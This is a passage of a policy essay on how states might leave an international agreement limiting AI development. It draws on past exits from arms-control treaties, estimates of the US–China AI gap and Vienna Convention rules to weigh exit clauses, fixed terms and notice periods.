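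The NPT survived North Korea's withdrawal partly because it doesn't limit the arsenals of the strongest states. An agreement like the MIRI draft would limit the United States and China above all. If either left, the other would be limiting its own AI development while its main rival pushed ahead. Treaties in which great powers limited each other are therefore a closer precedent, and they have a worse record. McNamara (2024), in *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence*, notes that the NPT has endured while many treaties between the United States and Russia have not.

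### Three exits by great powers

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 restricted defences against long-range missiles. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. New START, signed in 2010, capped American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons.

| | ABM Treaty | INF Treaty | New START |
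|---|---|---|---|
| Who acted | United States, December 2001 | United States, February 2019 | Russia, February 2023 |
| Stated reason | Missile threats from terrorists and "rogue states" | A banned Russian missile | American support for Ukraine |
| Notice | Six months, observed | Six months, but the United States suspended its obligations at once | None, because Russia suspended the treaty instead of leaving |
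| Alleged cheating | None given as a reason | Each side accused the other | Each side accused the other |
| Response | Russia dropped another treaty | Russia suspended its obligations too | The United States stopped sharing data |

The ABM exit was the most orderly. President George W. Bush argued that the Cold War was over and that the treaty prevented the United States from defending itself against new enemies, including North Korea. The United States waited out the full notice period but used the time to prepare. Two days after the treaty ended, builders broke ground on silos for interceptor missiles in Alaska. President Putin called the exit a mistake but said it did not threaten Russia. Russia then declared itself no longer bound by START II, which banned land-based missiles with multiple warheads but had never entered into force. Relations survived, and the two presidents had signed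 a new treaty on warheads three weeks before the ABM Treaty ended. In 2018, however, Putin presented new weapons as Russia's answer to the American withdrawal.

Before leaving the INF Treaty, the United States had said since 2014 that Russia was testing a banned cruise missile. Russia denied this and replied that American missile-defence launchers in Romania could fire banned missiles. American officials also complained that China, which had never joined the treaty, was free to build such weapons. Both sides suspended their obligations at the start of the six-month notice period, so the treaty restrained neither of them during it. The United States tested a missile of the banned type 16 days after the treaty ended.

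Russia refused to let New START inspectors return after the pandemic, and the United States declared it non-compliant. Russia could have withdrawn from the treaty with three months' notice, but it instead announced a suspension, which the treaty did not provide for, and promised to keep to the limits on warheads. The United States called the suspension legally invalid. The treaty expired in February 2026, after the one extension it allowed.

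A great power unhappy with an AI agreement might therefore announce a "suspension" and avoid the duties attached to leaving. The MIRI draft requires a state to surrender its chips only if it withdraws. Drafters could close this gap by barring members from suspending their obligations alone, and by treating a suspension of monitoring as the same breach as expelling inspectors.

These exits did not cause an immediate crisis, mainly because the other side lost little by responding late. Russia could still destroy the United States after the ABM Treaty ended, since a few dozen interceptors could not stop thousands of warheads. A country that fell behind in a race to superintelligence might have no such deterrent, so the calm reactions of 2002 and 2019 are weak evidence about how China or the United States would respond if the other left an AI agreement.

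### Does one exit lead to others?

The effect on the agreement depends on whether the departure threatens the members who stay. The United States left the Open Skies Treaty, which allowed unarmed observation flights over its members' territory, in November 2020, accusing Russia of restricting flights. Russia left thirteen months later, after failing to get the assurances it wanted that the remaining members would not share their images with the United States. More than thirty other states stayed in the treaty.

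By contrast, the United States has given notice of withdrawal from the Paris Agreement twice, and Finke records that no other state has left. But a state can stay in an agreement without being strongly committed to it. By September 2025, only 57 of the 194 parties had submitted climate plans due that February. American withdrawal made the agreement less effective and perhaps less fair, but it did not put any other member in sudden danger.

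A state outside an agreement can also cause several members to leave at once. Finland, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland left the treaty banning anti-personnel landmines between December 2025 and February 2026. All five border Russia, which never joined, and they gave the Russian threat as their reason. Norway also borders Russia but stayed in the treaty.

If the United States or China left an AI agreement, its departure would look much more like those from the Open Skies Treaty or the landmine treaty than those from the Paris Agreement. Whether the other followed would depend on what its leaders believed about superintelligence. If they thought that whoever built it first would control it, they would have to race. If they thought it would kill everyone whoever built it, racing would not protect them, and they would do better to stop the departing state. Many leaders would be unsure,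 and might prepare for a race while trying to prevent one.

Fear that a state will leave a treaty can do damage before any state leaves. Helfer explains that states have less reason to invest in carrying out a treaty if they expect others to enjoy its benefits and then leave, and that in extreme cases the whole treaty can unravel. Under an AI agreement, a government with this fear might comply on paper but keep its best research teams together and its power stations ready.

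### How far behind is China?

Finke assumes that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. That figure comes from Epoch AI's capability index, which combines many tests. On that index, Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen, but the data end in December 2025.

More recent estimates mostly fall between three and eight months. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and put it about eight months behind. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), estimates that two Chinese models are four to seven months behind on hacking. (Open-weight models are ones that anyone can download.) The lowest estimate is from *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, where Raschka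 (2026) calculated on 3 December that Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind the best closed models.

Some observers think the gap has gone. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, as quoted by Business Today (2026), said it had "effectively closed", with the top American model only 2.7% ahead in March. An earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K3, beat the leading American models in a test of front-end coding when it was released in July, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). But a week later, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported a large gap in hacking. Kimi K3 was given 41 known flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser and never ran code of its choice on the target, while the strongest models succeeded on 20 of the flaws on average.

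The size of the gap therefore depends on which ability matters, and a government worried about superintelligence would care most about how well a model does AI research. These comparisons also cover only released models, so they would miss any model a company or government keeps to itself.

In a LessWrong post, *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argue that the current gap matters less than what it would become if American companies slowed down. Some of China's AI ability comes from its own chips, researchers and data. Some also comes from the United States, through smuggled chips, spying and distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. If China left an agreement that had frozen American development, its developers could use distillation to catch up with the best American models. They would then have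 no stronger model to copy, so pulling ahead would probably be slower than catching up.

American restrictions may already be widening the gap. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) reports, citing people familiar with the companies, that safeguards against distillation helped delay the next flagship model from Z.AI, another Chinese developer. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all access to overseas computing power. An agreement could reverse this effect. If membership brought access to chips, as in the MIRI draft, China might give up frontier training for hardware that would make a later exit more dangerous.

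### The cost of leaving second

Suppose both countries have stopped, then one leaves and resumes at full speed, and the other restarts some months later. Suppose also that both progress equally fast once they restart.

| First to leave | Gap at the start | Other restarts after 3 months | Other restarts after 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | US ahead by 7 months | US ahead by 4 | China ahead by 5 |
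| China | US ahead by 3 months | Level | China ahead by 9 |
| United States | US ahead by 7 months | US ahead by 10 | US ahead by 19 |
| United States | US ahead by 3 months | US ahead by 6 | US ahead by 15 |

*Illustrative lead once both countries are running again*

A member could face the twelve-month delay under the MIRI draft if it gave notice only on the day its rival's exit took effect.

The delay sets the second country back by the same number of months however large the lead is. But with a seven-month lead, the United States could take three months to check the evidence and talk to China, and still be ahead when it restarted. If its lead were only three months, the same delay would erase it. American leaders would be tempted to restart at the first ambiguous sign, and Chinese leaders, knowing this, would be tempted to restart first. A small lead therefore makes the two countries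 more likely to start a race by mistake, even if neither wants one.

Assuming equal speed is pessimistic while China has fewer chips. In Gan's main example, a follower that is six months behind when a pause starts needs 12 months to catch up.

### Would it help to forbid exit?

The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties also covers whether a state may leave a treaty. The United States never ratified the convention but accepts many of its rules as customary law.

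Under Article 54, a state can leave a treaty in the way the treaty provides, or at any time if all the other parties consent. If the treaty has no exit clause, Article 56 lets a party leave only if the parties intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to leave, and the party must give at least twelve months' notice. Omitting an exit clause therefore comes close to banning exit, but states can still argue about what the negotiators intended, so drafters who want to forbid exit should do so explicitly.

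Even then, Article 62 gives a narrow way out. A state can leave after a fundamental change of circumstances that the parties did not foresee, but only if the original circumstances were an essential basis of their consent and the change radically transforms their remaining obligations. Finke finds it hard to predict which changes would qualify, but suggests that it could be enough for an outsider to gain a realistic chance of building more advanced AI than the members.

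This argument might well fail in court. People drafting AI agreements already discuss that danger at length, so a member could hardly call it unforeseen. An outsider's progress also puts members who obey the limits at a greater disadvantage, but it doesn't change what the limits require. In 1997, the International Court of Justice rejected a similar plea from Hungary, which had wanted to abandon a dam project with Slovakia, and said such pleas should succeed only in exceptional cases. A state also cannot rely on a change that its own violation caused.

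Finke prefers having no exit clause if no outsider could build frontier AI, citing the relative success of the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited warships, and the disputes over exits from the ABM Treaty and the NPT. But the naval treaty did allow exit. It ran until the end of 1936, and any member could end it then or later with two years' notice. Japan, which wanted a fleet as large as the American and British ones, gave notice in December 1934. The naval treaty is therefore better evidence for locking members in for a fixed period than for banning exit permanently.

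The case for allowing exit is that, as Helfer puts it, a broad exit clause works like an insurance policy. Governments do not know how a treaty will turn out or what their rivals will do, so more of them will join, and they will accept deeper commitments, if they can leave when things go badly. Finke, citing Koremenos and Nau's study of exit terms, also describes the right to withdraw as an incentive to take part. But the same clause makes it easier for members to leave at the worst time.

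Negotiators seem to adjust exit terms to the problem they face. Helfer reports that Barbara Koremenos, in a later book based on nearly 200 agreements, found longer notice periods where members were tempted to cheat. She also found that agreements barred withdrawal for a longer initial period where governments might go back on their own commitments. An AI agreement would have both problems, which suggests using both provisions. However, her findings describe what negotiators chose, and their choices may not have been wise.

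A ban on withdrawal would change little in practice for the United States and China, because nobody could force either to stay. The main benefit is that any departure would be a breach from the first day, so the other members would not have to argue over whether the withdrawal notice was valid. The main drawback is that either government might refuse to sign, and an agreement without both would not be worth having. Allowing withdrawal only on demanding terms therefore looks better than banning it.

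Domestic law could make a hasty exit harder. Helfer found that 43 of 190 written constitutions have rules on leaving treaties, and 39 of those require the legislature to approve at least some exits. In most other countries the executive has acted alone. President Carter ended the American defence treaty with Taiwan without asking Congress, and the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge. Congress has since barred presidents from leaving NATO without its approval, and it could do the same for an AI agreement. But such laws would restrain the United States much more than China, since authoritarian leaders can usually decide to leave a treaty on their own.

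### A fixed term

A middle course is to let the agreement run for a set time and then renew it. Finke recommends five years, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions under which AI development could safely resume. If the members could not agree on those conditions, they could extend the limits for two years or let them end. Finke would still allow a member to leave early in extraordinary circumstances.

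Governments may find it easier to promise restraint for five years than forever. But a fixed-term agreement ends if any party refuses to renew it. New START shows this risk, because it reached its final expiry date while Russia was refusing inspections, and the treaty allowed no further extension. Finke adds that an expiry date would give companies and other interested groups an obvious moment to lobby governments against renewal.

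The NPT's negotiators chose a better default, which was for the treaty to continue. They gave it an initial term of 25 years, after which a majority of members would decide whether to extend it indefinitely or for further fixed periods. The members could not choose to let it lapse, and in 1995 they extended it indefinitely. An AI agreement could similarly renew automatically unless the United States or China objected several months before the end of a term.

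If either country did object, the limits could end for everyone on the same date, as they did under the Washington Naval Treaty. Neither country would then have to obey the limits while the other was legally free of them, which would remove part of the incentive to leave first. A shared end date would not protect either country against a rival that started early in secret. It would also conflict with the MIRI draft's requirement that a departing state give up its chips, unless both countries gave theirs up together.

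Five years may be too long for a first term. In Gan's main example, cooperation breaks down after less than nineteen months because chips keep accumulating. A two-year term would be closer to that estimate, though still longer, and a cap on chip production would make a longer term safer. Frequent renewals are also risky, because each one gives both governments a reason to prepare for failure.

### Which leavers would resemble North Korea?

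North Korea's case is a good guide to how a smaller state with AI chips and a great power to protect it might leave. Such a state might join for access to chips, cheat, get caught, and shut out the inspectors before it announced its exit. Its protector could then block a collective penalty, as China helped to do in 2003. The agreement would probably survive, because the United States and China could keep restraining each other. The other members might have more leverage than NPT members had over North Korea, because most states would have to import replacement chips, while North Korea built its own reactor.

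The comparison with North Korea works less well for places that supply the AI industry. If the Netherlands stopped applying the agreement's export rules, the greatest danger would come from the chip-making machines it could sell to others. North Korea sold missile technology abroad and, according to American intelligence, helped Syria build a reactor, but the world's nuclear industry never depended on North Korea.

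North Korea is a poor guide to how the United States or China would leave an AI agreement. Neither needs to join an agreement to get a large AI industry, neither needs a protector, and sanctions on either would hurt every country that imposed them. Both would also already have some of the most advanced AI when they left. The American and Russian withdrawals from arms control treaties suggest that a leading power would complain for years, announce its decision openly, blame its rival or an outsider, and have its next weapon nearly ready by the end of the notice period.

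A leading power could also encourage a smaller state under its protection to leave. The smaller state could then host research that its protector had promised not to do, while the protector remained a member and waited for the results. The MIRI draft forbids members from helping with such research, but proving that a member had helped might take longer than the research itself. The other leading power would have to decide, probably on incomplete intelligence, whether its main rival had in effect left the agreement too.
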